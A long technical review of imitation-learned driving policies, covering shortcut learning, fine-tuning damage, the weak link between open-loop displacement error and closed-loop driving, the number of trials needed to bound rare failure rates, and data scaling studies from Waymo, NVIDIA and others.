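Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) report in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that larger networks can rely on shortcuts more than smaller ones. An overparameterised model has more than enough capacity to fit every training example. In one experiment, the researchers trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Most of the blond people were women, so gender was a shortcut and blond men were the rare group. The researchers weighted the loss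 so that the four groups (blond men, blond women, non-blond men and non-blond women) counted equally.

The smallest network had an error of 25.6% in its worst group. Larger networks had a lower average error, but their error in the worst group rose above 60%. In a second task, the networks had to tell waterbirds from landbirds and could use the background as a shortcut. A small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best model that fitted every training example.

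Sagawa and colleagues think that training favours whichever solution requires the least memorising. In their artificial dataset of 3,000 examples, the shortcut gives the wrong answer in 300, which a model relying on it has to memorise. The real cue is noisier and is wrong in about 16% of cases, so a model relying on it would have to memorise roughly 480. If the shortcut were wrong half the time, it would have 1,500 exceptions, and relying on the real cue would require less memorising. Consistent with this, in simulations with groups of equal size, increasing model size no longer harmed performance on the worst group.

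Throwing data away helped a great deal. When the researchers kept only 3.4% of the celebrity photographs, chosen so that all four groups were the same size, a large network's worst-group error was 15.1%, lower than that of any network they trained on the full set with weighting. But the cut changed the mix as well as the amount, so it is more like removing the 9,000 commuter hours than recording less of everything.

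On its own, this theory doesn't predict harm from more of the same data. Ten times as many examples would mean ten times as many exceptions to memorise for either cue, so the ratio between them would stay the same. If the dataset became too large for the network to memorise, the network would behave more like a small one, and the rare group should benefit.

A different kind of damage can occur when a network starts with weights from earlier training. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuning, which adjusts all of such a network's weights for a new task, with adjusting only the last layer. Over ten image datasets, fine-tuning was more accurate on images like those in the new training data (85% against 83%) but less accurate on different ones (59% against 66%).

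A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂, and earlier training has produced the feature 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which the last layer multiplies by v. In all the new training examples, x₂ happens to be zero.

If the feature stays fixed, training gives v = 2, and the output is correct for any x₁ and x₂. If training can also change the feature, and v starts at zero, gradient descent in very small steps ends with v ≈ 0.94 and the feature 1.06x₁ + 0.5x₂. The output is still correct whenever x₂ is zero, but its coefficient on x₂ is now 0.47 instead of 1. This happens because training changed the feature's weight on x₁ but not its weight on x₂, so the last layer's weight v is right for x₁ and too small for x₂.

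Kumar and colleagues found, in both their analysis and their experiments, that stopping early doesn't solve this. Training the last layer first and then the whole network raised accuracy on unfamiliar images by 10 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. The harm appeared when the earlier features were good and the new conditions were very different. Neither they nor Sagawa and colleagues tested whether more training data makes the harm worse.

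### Which of these could explain the 2019 result?

Codevilla and colleagues found the largest decline on empty roads in a new town with new weather. Any explanation also has to account for the results in familiar conditions, where the extra ninety hours of data barely changed the share of completed trips and the car ran fewer red lights.

A peak in the learning curve is a poor explanation for the result. Double descent theory covers test cases drawn from the same source as the training data, so a peak should have raised the error in the familiar town too. The training method also made a peak less likely, because it used dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off random parts of the network, and stopped when the error on held-out driving kept rising.

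There is no direct evidence that the mix of training data changed, and this explanation is plausible only if the 10 hours were not a random sample of the 100. A worse mix should also have lowered success in familiar conditions, at least in dense traffic, but success there barely changed.

The change of surroundings is the explanation that fits best. The car behaved better at familiar traffic lights and worse at unfamiliar ones, as one would expect from a policy that has learned the training town too specifically. Damage to the pretrained features would help explain why 100 hours of data gave the best results only when the network did not start from ImageNet weights. It can't be the full explanation, because the car got stuck more often with more data even without those weights. Reliance on speed, or on some other shortcut, probably also contributed.

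One possible explanation is that more data led to longer training. With 10 hours of data, repeated images may have made the held-out error rise sooner, so training on 100 hours may have lasted longer. This would have given the network more time to adapt to one town and alter its original features. Codevilla and colleagues do not report how many training steps each policy took.

None of these explanations predicts that, on empty roads, more data would do harm only when both the town and the weather were new. That result is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning fails when conditions change a lot, but it could also come from an unlucky training run.

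Researchers could easily check the mix of situations by counting how often the car stands still, turns or brakes for pedestrians in the 10-hour and 100-hour datasets. If the proportions match, a change in how common these situations are can't be the cause of the decline. Otherwise, they could retrain on random 10-hour samples and see whether the decline remains.

If the learning curve has a peak, it should come at more hours of training data for a larger network, which can fit more examples. Stronger regularisation should flatten the peak. Training 18-layer and 34-layer networks on 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 hours of data, and testing them in the familiar town, would show whether there is a peak.

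To test for damage to the pretrained features, researchers could freeze the image network and train only the later layers, once on 10 hours of driving data and once on 100. The frozen network might be poor at recognizing traffic lights, since it learned from photographs of other things, but the test depends only on the difference between the two policies. If the 100-hour policy no longer does worse in the new town and weather, changes to the image network caused the decline. Freezing the image network leaves the speed shortcut available, because CILRS receives its speed after that network. If the 100-hour policy still stalls more often, researchers could then test both policies with false speed readings.

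## Does accuracy on recorded driving predict how well a car drives?

Letting a new policy drive is slow and expensive, even in a simulator, so developers often judge it first by open-loop evaluation on recordings left out of training. The usual measures are displacement errors, which are distances between the planned path and the recorded one. Suppose each path has T points at fixed time intervals, with pₜ the planned position at point t and aₜ the recorded position. The average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE) are

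ADE = (1/T) × Σₜ |pₜ − aₜ|

FDE = |p_T − a_T|

The mean ADE over a test set is an imitation loss computed on new recordings, with distance as ℓ, so it misses the same problems as the training loss.

Suppose a car is travelling at 8 m/s when a pedestrian steps out 18 metres ahead. The recorded driver brakes at 2 m/s² and stops after 16 metres. One policy plans to brake at 1.6 m/s² and another at 4 m/s². The table gives the distance each path covers in metres.

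| Path | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driver | 7 | 12 | 15 | 16 | – | – |
| Gentle braking | 7.2 | 12.8 | 16.8 | 19.2 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Hard braking | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5.0 | 8.0 |

The gentle path has less than a third of the hard path's average error, but a car following it hits the pedestrian after about 3.4 seconds, at about 2.5 m/s. On the hard path, the car stops 10 metres short. Neither formula includes the pedestrian's position.

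### Rankings that disagree

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer in the CARLA simulator, while the automated expert still controlled the throttle and brake. They varied the amount of training data (from 0.2 to 80 hours), the network's depth, the loss and other choices. Each network attempted 25 trips in a new town with new weather, and the researchers compared its success rate with its squared steering error on recordings from that town.

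Among the half of the networks with the lowest error, the correlation between error and success had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Differences in error account for about 15% of the variation in success among these networks. Leaving out the worse half usually weakens a correlation because it narrows the range of errors, but a developer choosing between good networks faces the same narrow range.

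Absolute error had a stronger correlation, at 0.61. The correlation for squared error rose to 0.77 when the recordings included images from side cameras facing 30 degrees left and right. Those images resemble the view from a car that has turned off course, so they test whether the policy would steer back.

Two of the networks had similar average errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of its trips. In a turn, the one that crashed made a large steering mistake that lasted too briefly to affect its average much.

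The study also compares 0.2, 1, 5 and 25 hours of data, a comparison that Codevilla's thesis later reported. In the training town, going from 0.2 hours to 1 hour cut the squared error from 0.0086 to 0.0025 but did not improve success. Going from 5 to 25 hours raised the error slightly, from 0.0005 to 0.0007, but the network completed four more of its 25 trips.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that the open-loop ranking of planners can be the reverse of the closed-loop ranking. They tested planners in 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan, each lasting 15 seconds. Every planner received the exact positions of other road users, so poor vision can't explain the results. Both scores range from 0 to 100. The open-loop score depends on errors in position and heading over eight seconds, while the closed-loop score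 depends on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort.

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | 86 | 54 |
| IDM | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 92 |

IDM is a rule more than twenty years old that follows the lane centre and keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. PDM-Open is a small network that receives only the centre line of its route and the car's own recent motion, and no information about other cars. IDM loses open-loop points when it picks a different lane from the human driver, even if both lanes are fine. PDM-Open tends to predict the human's lane, but when it drives, its small errors build up and it can leave the road.

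PDM-Closed simulates 15 variants of IDM and follows the best one. PDM-Hybrid uses a network to adjust PDM-Closed's path, but only at points more than two seconds ahead. The simulated car's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the driving stays the same, but the open-loop score doubles from 42 to 84.

PDM-Closed has an advantage in this test because it chooses between its variants with a formula much like the closed-loop score. IDM lacks this advantage but still drove better than all the learned planners in the comparison.

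### Planning a path without looking at the road

On nuScenes, a public dataset of mostly routine driving, a policy can have a low displacement error without using a camera. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on only the car's speed, acceleration, recent positions and route instruction. Its average error over three seconds was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a much larger system that also uses cameras.

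The recent positions come from a human driver rather than the policy, and could reveal the path the network has to predict. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed them, and their version of the network still had an error of 0.35 metres. They point out that 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving, where keeping the same speed and direction is usually enough. Their network's planned paths hit the edge of the road more often than those of UniAD, another camera-based system (2.93% against 1.59%), but displacement error did not reflect this difference.

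Li and colleagues also gave VAD false inputs, similar to the false speed readings that could expose a shortcut in CILRS. When they blanked the camera images, VAD's error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the images intact but reported half the true speed, the error rose to 3.19 metres. VAD had evidently learned to plan mainly from the car's own motion.

Displacement error may be more useful when the recordings contain harder driving. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which compares five systems in more varied scenarios, the camera-free network had both the largest displacement error and the worst closed-loop driving. Waymo has also found that open-loop and closed-loop results both improve with scale. But in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (2026), Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues note that new network designs have often improved open-loop scores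 much more than closed-loop scores. UniAD and VAD succeed on only about 16% and 15% of the 220 routes in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA.

### Newer scores for rare situations

Researchers have responded with harder recordings and scores that depend on more than distance from the recorded path. WOD-E2E, Waymo's dataset of rare situations, contains 4,021 clips in 11 categories, such as construction zones, debris and emergency vehicles. Xu and colleagues argue that displacement error is a poor measure in these situations because several different paths may be acceptable. Trained raters found the moment when the car had to make a decision and scored three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a serious fault, such as a near miss, or 1 for a minor one, such as unnecessary braking.

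The resulting Rater Feedback Score compares a policy's path with the three rated paths at three and five seconds. A policy that is close enough to a rated path gets that path's rating. For a car travelling at 11 m/s or more, the limits are 4 metres lengthways and 1 metre sideways at three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at five seconds. They shrink at lower speeds, down to half these values. Outside the limits, the score is

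rating × 0.1^(r − 1)

where r is the lengthways or sideways distance divided by its limit, whichever is larger. The policy keeps its best score out of the three at each time. The final score is the average over the two times, or 4 if the average is lower.

The pedestrian example shows a weakness in this formula. Suppose the raters give the recorded driver's path a 10. At 8 m/s, the lengthways limits are about 3.4 metres at three seconds and 6.1 metres at five. The gentle path is 1.8 metres too far along at three seconds and 4 metres too far at five, so it scores 10 even though it hits the pedestrian. The hard path scores 4, unless another rated path resembles it. Rating the collision path 0 would not help, because the formula counts only the policy's best match.

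Xu and colleagues checked that the score rises with changes that should help in rare situations. It rose from 7.14 to 7.22 when they trained a model on the dataset, to 7.30 when they added more cameras, and to 7.39 when the model sampled several paths. Across 19 submissions to Waymo's public leaderboard, the score was only mildly related to ADE, so it measures something different. Neither check compares the score with how the policies drive.

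*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct test. People compared a policy's path with the expert's in 151 WOD-E2E scenes and decided whether the difference added a danger. AI agents and human reviewers then sorted the dangers into 32 types based on California's driver handbook, ranging from likely collisions to poor-quality driving.

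Of the three policies tested, Poutine had the lowest displacement error, 2.44 metres, but added a danger in 65% of scenes. RAP had the highest error, 2.62 metres, and added a danger in 51%. Poutine added dangers involving collisions in 17% of scenes, compared with 9% for RAP. Even among the paths with the highest Rater Feedback Scores, 40% added a danger.

For any one policy, larger displacement errors tended to come with more dangers. This relationship was weaker across different policies, so the error is less reliable for choosing between them. The project's own researchers agreed on the labels for 79% of scenes, and other annotators were less consistent. The labels are also judgements of planned paths, so they do not show what would happen if the policies drove.

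In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) compare open-loop measures with driving. They ran 82 versions of a policy on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km, and scored each version for route completion and traffic offences. The correlation with driving was 0.22 for a measure that checks only whether the policy steers left, right or straight on, and 0.56 for one that counts steering errors larger than a tenth of the driver's steering angle. Both measures had correlations of about 0.65 in the 2018 study.

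The paper's own measure gives errors more weight when the policy is uncertain. It runs the network several times on the same input, with random parts switched off each time, and multiplies the network's error by a power of the variance in its outputs. Its correlation with the driving score was 0.69, or 0.80 when it used disagreement within a group of networks instead of this variance.

Those correlations may not hold for unrelated designs. Many of the 82 versions are the same network at different stages of training or with parts switched off, and the researchers tuned how their measure combines several kinds of error. On small robot vehicles, the measure did best in short staged tests, but an unweighted error followed the driving score more closely on longer outdoor routes. The measure could also fail to detect a mistake the network makes confidently, such as staying stopped at a green light.

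### Planning a turn and making one

In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a large gap between how well policies plan an ordinary right-angle turn at a junction and how well they drive it. They tested six published policies and one of their own on 269 turns from three simulators that reconstruct real recorded scenes. They also used NAVSIM, the benchmark that scores four-second paths, to test plans for 2,406 recorded moments when the human driver was turning.

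Four of the published policies planned an acceptable turn in 86% to 95% of the NAVSIM samples. When the same policies drove in simulation, they passed 9% to 68% of the turns, depending on the policy and the simulator, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. Replays of the recorded human drives passed 88% to 100% of the turns.

NAVSIM hides the problem because each of these plans starts from the human driver's position. In about half of the samples, the car is already turning, so the policy only has to continue. When a policy drives the car into the junction itself, the car may be pointing slightly the wrong way on arrival or partway through. When Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to the junction, one policy failed 14 of 44 turns that it had passed without the rotation.

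They also took 71 failed turns and corrected each plan by the car's heading error, typically less than two degrees. With this correction, the car made 36 of the turns, compared with only 3 when the correction was the same size but in a random direction. The policies had therefore come close to making many of these turns but did not correct a small heading error of a kind that recordings of human driving seldom contain.

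Closed-loop driving in a simulator tests whether a policy can cope with its own mistakes, but success in one simulator is weak evidence of success in another, let alone on a road. Five of the policies had each been trained, or had results reported, by their developers on one of the three simulators. On average, they passed 64% of the turns in the simulator their developers had used, but 36% in the other two. One policy, WA-JEPA, passed 68% of the turns in HUGSIM and 9% in AlpaSim.

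### Three hundred trials for each kind of situation

Even a perfect simulator would need many trials to measure rare failures. Suppose a policy fails in a share q of the trials of some situation, and the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − q)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that q is below 1%, a policy with q = 1% must have at most a 5% chance of passing the test:

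0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That means 299 trials without a failure. If the policy fails once, the requirement rises to about 473. Showing that q is below 0.1% takes nearly 3,000 trials without a failure. By the same calculation, 25 successful trips, the number in many CARLA tests, show only that the failure rate is below about 11%.

The 299 trials cover one kind of situation, and success with cyclists is weak evidence of success with fallen ladders. Testing each of the 11 WOD-E2E categories this way would take 3,289 trials. The dataset's test set has 1,505 clips, or about 137 per category if spread evenly. Success in all 137 would only put the failure rate for that category below about 2.2%. The categories are also broad, and one covers animals, broken glass and flooded roads.

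Testing rare situations on public roads takes an impractical number of miles. If a situation comes up once every 100,000 miles, a fleet has to drive about 30 million miles to encounter it 299 times. The developer would have to start again after changing the policy, which is a strong reason to use simulators despite their flaws.

Repeated trials in the same place provide less evidence than the same number of trials in different places. Gao and colleagues started the car in eight slightly different ways at each of 99 turns in HUGSIM, for 792 trials. But the turns are at only 22 places, and a policy that fails once at an awkward junction is likely to fail there again. After accounting for this, the researchers could tell the policies apart in only 4 of 21 pairs.

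The same problem affects the collision rates on nuScenes. Zhai and colleagues note that their network's rate of 0.19% and VAD's rate of 0.14% differ by two or three samples out of 4,819.

### What an overall average hides

Suppose that rare situations make up 1% of a policy's trips, and that it fails in 20% of them but never in common ones. Its overall failure rate is 0.2%. In a test of 299 trips chosen at random, about three will involve a rare situation, and the policy has a 55% chance of finishing without a failure. If it does, the developer could correctly report that the overall failure rate is below 1%. In a test of 299 rare situations, the policy would fail about 60 times.

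Average accuracy can hide differences that appear when straight driving and turns are scored separately. In the 2018 study, Codevilla and colleagues also examined three networks that predict from real dashboard videos whether a driver will accelerate, brake or turn left or right. Overall, the weakest was right 78.0% of the time and the best 83.3%. These two were almost equal on straight driving, at 90.0% and 90.4%, but in turns they scored 32.4% and 50.7%.

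Breaking results down by driving situation can also reverse a conclusion. When Li and colleagues trained a camera-based policy to recognise the road layout as well as plan a path, its overall collision rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%. The rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns, which make up 13% of the test scenes, but this was outweighed by an increase in collisions on straight roads. Displacement error would have been misleading even for turns alone, because it rose from 0.81 to 0.89 metres while collisions fell.

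With around 630 turning samples, though, that improvement is a drop from about 14 collisions to 5, and some of the samples come from the same drives. Without the number of trials and a margin of error for each separate result, a developer may mistake a chance difference for progress.

How scenarios are grouped also matters. HUGSIM divides its scenarios into four levels of difficulty, but the harder levels mainly add vehicles, including some that deliberately steer into the car. A poor score on those levels could mean that a policy can't avoid these vehicles or that it can't turn left. Two policies both scored 0.46 on HUGSIM overall, but one passed 51% of the turns and the other 68%. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend reporting success for each manoeuvre alongside the overall score.

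Testing rare situations separately also makes better use of a limited number of trials, because a developer can run as many trials of each situation as the margin of error requires. The developer can still calculate an overall failure rate by multiplying each situation's failure rate by its share of real driving and adding the results. In the example, the overall rate is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0%, or 0.2%, and the developer can also see the 20% failure rate in the rare situation.

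## Do much larger driving datasets keep improving the driver?

The 2019 experiment used at most 100 hours of driving around one simulated town. Later studies by Waymo, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Chinese carmaker Li Auto used between 8,000 and 447,000 hours of real driving. In all three, policies copied recorded drivers more closely as the training data grew, but the evidence on how well they drive is more mixed. Waymo's policies failed less often, NVIDIA's stopped improving early, and Li Auto's kept getting better at following a route while their safety improved more slowly.

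### Fitting a curve to a few training runs

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates performance to the amount of data, model size or computation. The simplest form is a power law:

y = β × x^c

In the power law y = βx^c, y is the error and x is the amount of training data. If more data lowers the error, c is negative. Taking logarithms gives a straight line, log y = log β + c × log x, so researchers can find β and c by linear regression on a handful of training runs. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by 2^c. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained policies on 10,000 to 4 million recorded demonstrations, or up to about 30,000 hours. They found c = −0.188 for average displacement error, so each doubling lowered the error by about 12%.

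A power law falls towards zero, which displacement error can't do as long as careful drivers in the same position act differently. Many fits therefore add a floor, ε∞:

y = ε∞ + β × x^c

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, fitted this curve to NVIDIA policies trained on ten datasets. The datasets ranged from 16 to 8,192 hours of driving, and each contained the previous one and was twice as long. They measured error as final displacement error at three seconds, scaled so that the highest value was 1. The fit gave β = 1.358, c = −0.396 and a floor of 0.543. At 8,192 hours the curve is at 0.581, so even unlimited driving of the same kind would lower the error by less than 7%. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% would take 29,000, and 5% would take 273,000.

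Extrapolations from the smaller datasets were mostly too optimistic. A curve fitted to datasets of up to 2,048 hours predicted that the policy would need 4,793 hours to reach an error that actually took 8,192. For turns, the prediction was only 2,789 hours. The curve also applies only to the network it was fitted to. A larger network, with 31.5 million weights instead of 18.4 million, matched the smaller one's 8,192-hour error with about 3,000 hours.

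### More computation is not the same as more hours

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo (2025) varied the computation spent on training in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. They trained 84 models, with 0.9 million to 118 million weights, on 447,000 hours of driving data. The models receive the positions and recent movements of road users, the road layout and the state of the traffic lights, but no camera images. They predict how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds.

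With a fixed amount of computation, a larger model can be trained on fewer examples. A model that is too small lacks capacity, and one that is too large is trained on too few examples, so a plot of loss against model size is U-shaped, with the best size for that budget at the bottom. Baniodeh and colleagues made this comparison for seven budgets. According to their fitted curves, with ten times as much computation, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and is trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best loss at each budget fell roughly as a power law with a floor. The researchers suspect that the floor comes mainly from the limited dataset, overlapping examples and simplified inputs, though the unpredictability of road users may also contribute.

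All 84 models drew their examples from the same 447,000 hours of driving, and those with smaller budgets simply trained for fewer steps. The study therefore does not show how a policy would perform if it trained repeatedly on the same 10,000 hours. Waymo built the dataset by sampling 30-second segments from nearly 6 million drives by its safety drivers, filtering them and removing duplicates to keep the data valid, interesting and diverse.

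### Do the policies drive better?

To test driving, Baniodeh and colleagues briefly retrained each model to follow a route and ran it in 30-second simulated scenarios they had chosen for interest and variety. Models trained with more computation had fewer failures, and the decline followed a curve much like the loss curve. They caution that the study covers too narrow a range of computation to establish a law for driving performance.

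A scenario counts as a failure if the policy causes a collision, or if it makes significantly more or less progress than the human driver did. The total could therefore fall even if collisions did not. A car that stayed stopped at a green light would count as a failure, so the result is relevant to the inertia problem. However, the test partly corrects for hesitation. At every step, the system samples 128 plans and picks one that is typical of the sample, with a bonus for progress. The researchers tuned this bonus for each model so that all models were about equally assertive, which could hide a growing tendency to stay stopped.

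Naumann and colleagues tested their policies in NVIDIA's simulator on two highway scenarios with little traffic, and measured how far the car drove on average before leaving the drivable area. The distance rose until the training set reached 256 hours, then levelled off at about a kilometre, although the error on recordings kept falling as the training set doubled five more times. Making the training images look more like the simulator's didn't help, nor did enlarging the part of the network that plans the path.

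When a car runs off a nearly empty highway every kilometre, drift is a likelier cause than a lack of rare examples, as Naumann and colleagues suggest. More recordings of ordinary lane keeping do little to reduce drift.

Zheng and colleagues tested their policies in 100 scenes reconstructed from real recordings. Scores for efficiency and navigation rose steadily with more data, while the score for obeying traffic rules rose unevenly. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, but the gains slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. They suggest that small differences in the path stop mattering for safety in most scenes, so further progress may depend more on which situations the data contain. They also acknowledge that the driving tests and the tests on recordings used different sets of scenes, which may explain some of the contrast between the results.

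Baniodeh and colleagues argue that earlier studies found a mismatch between open-loop and closed-loop results because they compared policies with different designs. Design differences can't explain the NVIDIA plateau, which appeared when only the amount of training data increased.

Design seems to affect whether more data improves driving. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces BevAD, a policy that learns only by imitation. BevAD improves strongly with more data and succeeds on 72.7% of the Bench2Drive routes, compared with about 15% for UniAD and VAD.

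Part of the improvement came from giving the planner less detail. BevAD turns its camera images into a grid of features seen from above. When Holtz and colleagues cut the grid from 10,000 cells to 375 by dropping the edges and merging neighbouring cells, the success rate of an early version rose from 36% to 57%. Its error on recordings barely changed, falling from 1.45 to 1.43 metres. With the full grid, the planner had often attended to distant, irrelevant places, and the researchers suspect that it had memorised landmarks from the training drives.

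### Uncommon manoeuvres and rare situations

Naumann and colleagues report results separately for lane keeping (91.8% of their data), turns (5.2%) and lane changes (3%). By their fitted curves, increasing the training data from 16 to 8,192 hours lowered the error by about 42% for lane keeping, 41% for turns and 30% for lane changes, the rarest of the three. With 8,192 hours, the error was still 1.73 metres in turns and 1.54 metres in lane changes, compared with 0.88 metres in lane keeping.

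The overall average understated how much left and right cameras helped in some maneuvers. In a test with 512 hours of data, adding them lowered the error in turns and lane changes by 4% to 5% but made almost no difference to lane keeping.

Turns and lane changes are still ordinary driving, but Zheng and colleagues studied situations closer to rare ones. They sorted 2 million demonstrations into 23 types and picked two on which the policy did badly. Judging by the labels, one is changing lanes towards a side road and the other is joining a main road from a side road. They then increased the number of examples of these types while keeping the total at 2 million.

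| Situation | Demonstrations | Share of the data | Average displacement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change towards a side road | 4,972 | 0.25% | 0.788 |
| | 7,218 | 0.36% | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 1.09% | 0.529 |
| Joining a main road | 643 | 0.03% | 0.786 |
| | 1,485 | 0.07% | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.13% | 0.593 |

The largest increases lowered the error by 33% for the lane change and 25% for joining a main road. (The paper gives the second figure as 22.8%, which doesn't match its own before and after values.)

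Demonstrations of joining a main road initially made up 0.03% of the data, the same share as the long tail in Waymo's logs. Adding 1,926 demonstrations, or about 14 hours at the dataset's average length, cut the error by a quarter. If this situation followed the overall power law, untargeted recording would need about 4.5 times as much data for the same improvement, or roughly 7 million extra demonstrations.

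This is good evidence that the number of relevant examples matters more than the size of the log. But the comparison covers only errors on recordings, and it doesn't include the other 21 types, which were left with fewer examples so that the total stayed constant.

More data can also help in situations that the training set leaves out. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues removed all examples of steering around an obstacle on a highway and of waiting to turn. With 50,000 demonstrations of other situations, the policy's error was larger in the missing situations than in similar ones it had trained on. The gap narrowed quickly as the training set grew to 2 million demonstrations, and for the highway obstacle it disappeared. The researchers think the policy combined fast driving with steering around obstacles at low speed, both of which were in its training data. Other situations, such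 as a child running into the road, may be harder to piece together from familiar ones.

### What a policy learns from more driving

A recorded path gives a model only a few numbers to learn from at each moment, while a camera image contains far more. *DriveVLA-W0* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained large policies to predict camera images as well as the driver's actions. It tested two designs with 7 to 8 billion weights, one that converts images into codes from a fixed set and one that uses continuous features. The table shows their average displacement error in metres.

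| Policy | 70,000 frames | 700,000 frames | 70 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image codes, actions only | 2.85 | 1.54 | 1.48 |
| Image codes, actions and images | 2.75 | 1.60 | 1.06 |
| Continuous features, actions only | 3.15 | 1.42 | 1.11 |
| Continuous features, actions and images | 2.53 | 1.34 | 1.06 |

For the design with image codes, the last hundredfold increase in data lowered displacement error by only 4% without image prediction and by 34% with it. For the design with continuous features, it lowered the error by about a fifth either way. Li and colleagues conclude that predicting images increases the benefit of more data, but for displacement error this is true of only the first design. The collision rate supports their conclusion better, because with continuous features the same increase in data lowered it by 22% without image prediction and by 41% with it.

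The test set has only 100 scenarios, and both scores are for planned paths, so the experiment doesn't show whether the policies drive better. The training data also had a higher share of difficult and dangerous events than ordinary driving does.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined whether planning and the prediction of other vehicles improve together inside a policy. They trained small behaviour-cloning policies on 100 to 80,000 nine-second scenes (up to 200 hours) and froze them. They then trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from a policy's internal activity where another vehicle would be one to four seconds later. If this probe does better than one given only the policy's inputs, the policy has computed something useful about the other vehicle. They trained a second set of probes to predict the car's own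 future position.

With more data, the policies represented their own plans more strongly. Their prediction of other vehicles improved up to about 10,000 scenes and then levelled off, and it improved much more for vehicles driving straight than for vehicles turning or reversing. With more data, the policies also got better at ignoring distant vehicles, but not at identifying which nearby vehicle was getting closer. Before a collision, the probe's signal for the other vehicle became strong only in the last second, which is usually too late to avoid the crash.

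The researchers then edited a policy's internal prediction, for instance by correcting a mistake about where another vehicle was going. The policy's plan, as read by a probe, changed in 36 of 59 cases, often for the better. This suggests that poor prediction limits planning, though a changed plan inside the network may not prevent a crash.

Training on more scenes reduced the learned driver's spurious dependence on other traffic but did not eliminate it. When Jeon and colleagues removed all the other vehicles from a scene, which should make driving easier, the car still left the road more often.

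### Plateaus and declines

Most of these studies found that driving performance plateaued or improved more slowly, but Jeon and colleagues' results include a decline. In simulation, the share of cars that reached their goal rose from 30% with 100 scenes to 71% with 20,000, then fell to 57% with 40,000 and 59% with 80,000. Jeon and colleagues describe this as saturation. Each figure is an average over three seeds. The standard deviation was only 2 points at 20,000 scenes and 3 points at 80,000, but it was about 16 points at 10,000 and 40,000, so the peak may be partly due to lucky training runs.

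As in 2019, the extra failures seem to be mostly cars that neither crashed nor left the road but still did not arrive, though the cause was probably different. Too little capacity or too little training would explain the decline better than overfitting, because the policies did equally badly on the scenes they had trained on, where success fell from 71% to 58%. They all had only 1.4 million weights, and training went through the data about 49 times with 10,000 scenes but only 13 times with 80,000. Traffic lights can't have played a part, because the simulator couldn't handle scenes that contained them.

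Li and colleagues found a clearer decline, though not in every policy, when the added data had a different mix of driving situations. They compared training only on NAVSIM, which concentrates on difficult driving, with training first on the larger and more routine nuPlan dataset. Training on nuPlan first lowered the NAVSIM score of one policy with 7 billion weights from 77.9 to 71.6, and that of the image-code policy from 68.7 to 62.2. The researchers think these policies had adapted too closely to nuPlan's ordinary manoeuvres. But the same extra training raised the score of a policy with 50 million weights from 79.2 to 83.6, and the image-code policy gained nearly 5 points instead of losing 6.5 when it also learned to predict images.

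Other recent work also found that adding training data can lower a driver's score. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts the open-source driving system openpilot to drive in scenes reconstructed from recordings. Removing a block of additional imitation examples raised the adapted system's closed-loop score by 0.033 (interval 0.014 to 0.054). *DriveZero* (2026) reports that adding simulated driving lowered a policy's score by 1.8 points in the first stage of a benchmark but raised it by 8.3 points in the harder second stage. Whether the simulated driving helped therefore depends on which situations the developer cares about.

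Simulated data may also stop helping beyond some amount. *SimScale* (2025) adds simulated driving to a fixed amount of real driving and fits a parabola to the score against the logarithm of the total amount of data, so the fitted curve can level off or turn down. Its larger models gained more from the added data. *OpenLongTail* (2026) found that synthetic videos of rare events made policies more robust in simulation, but that the benefit depended on how well the source videos matched the target situations.

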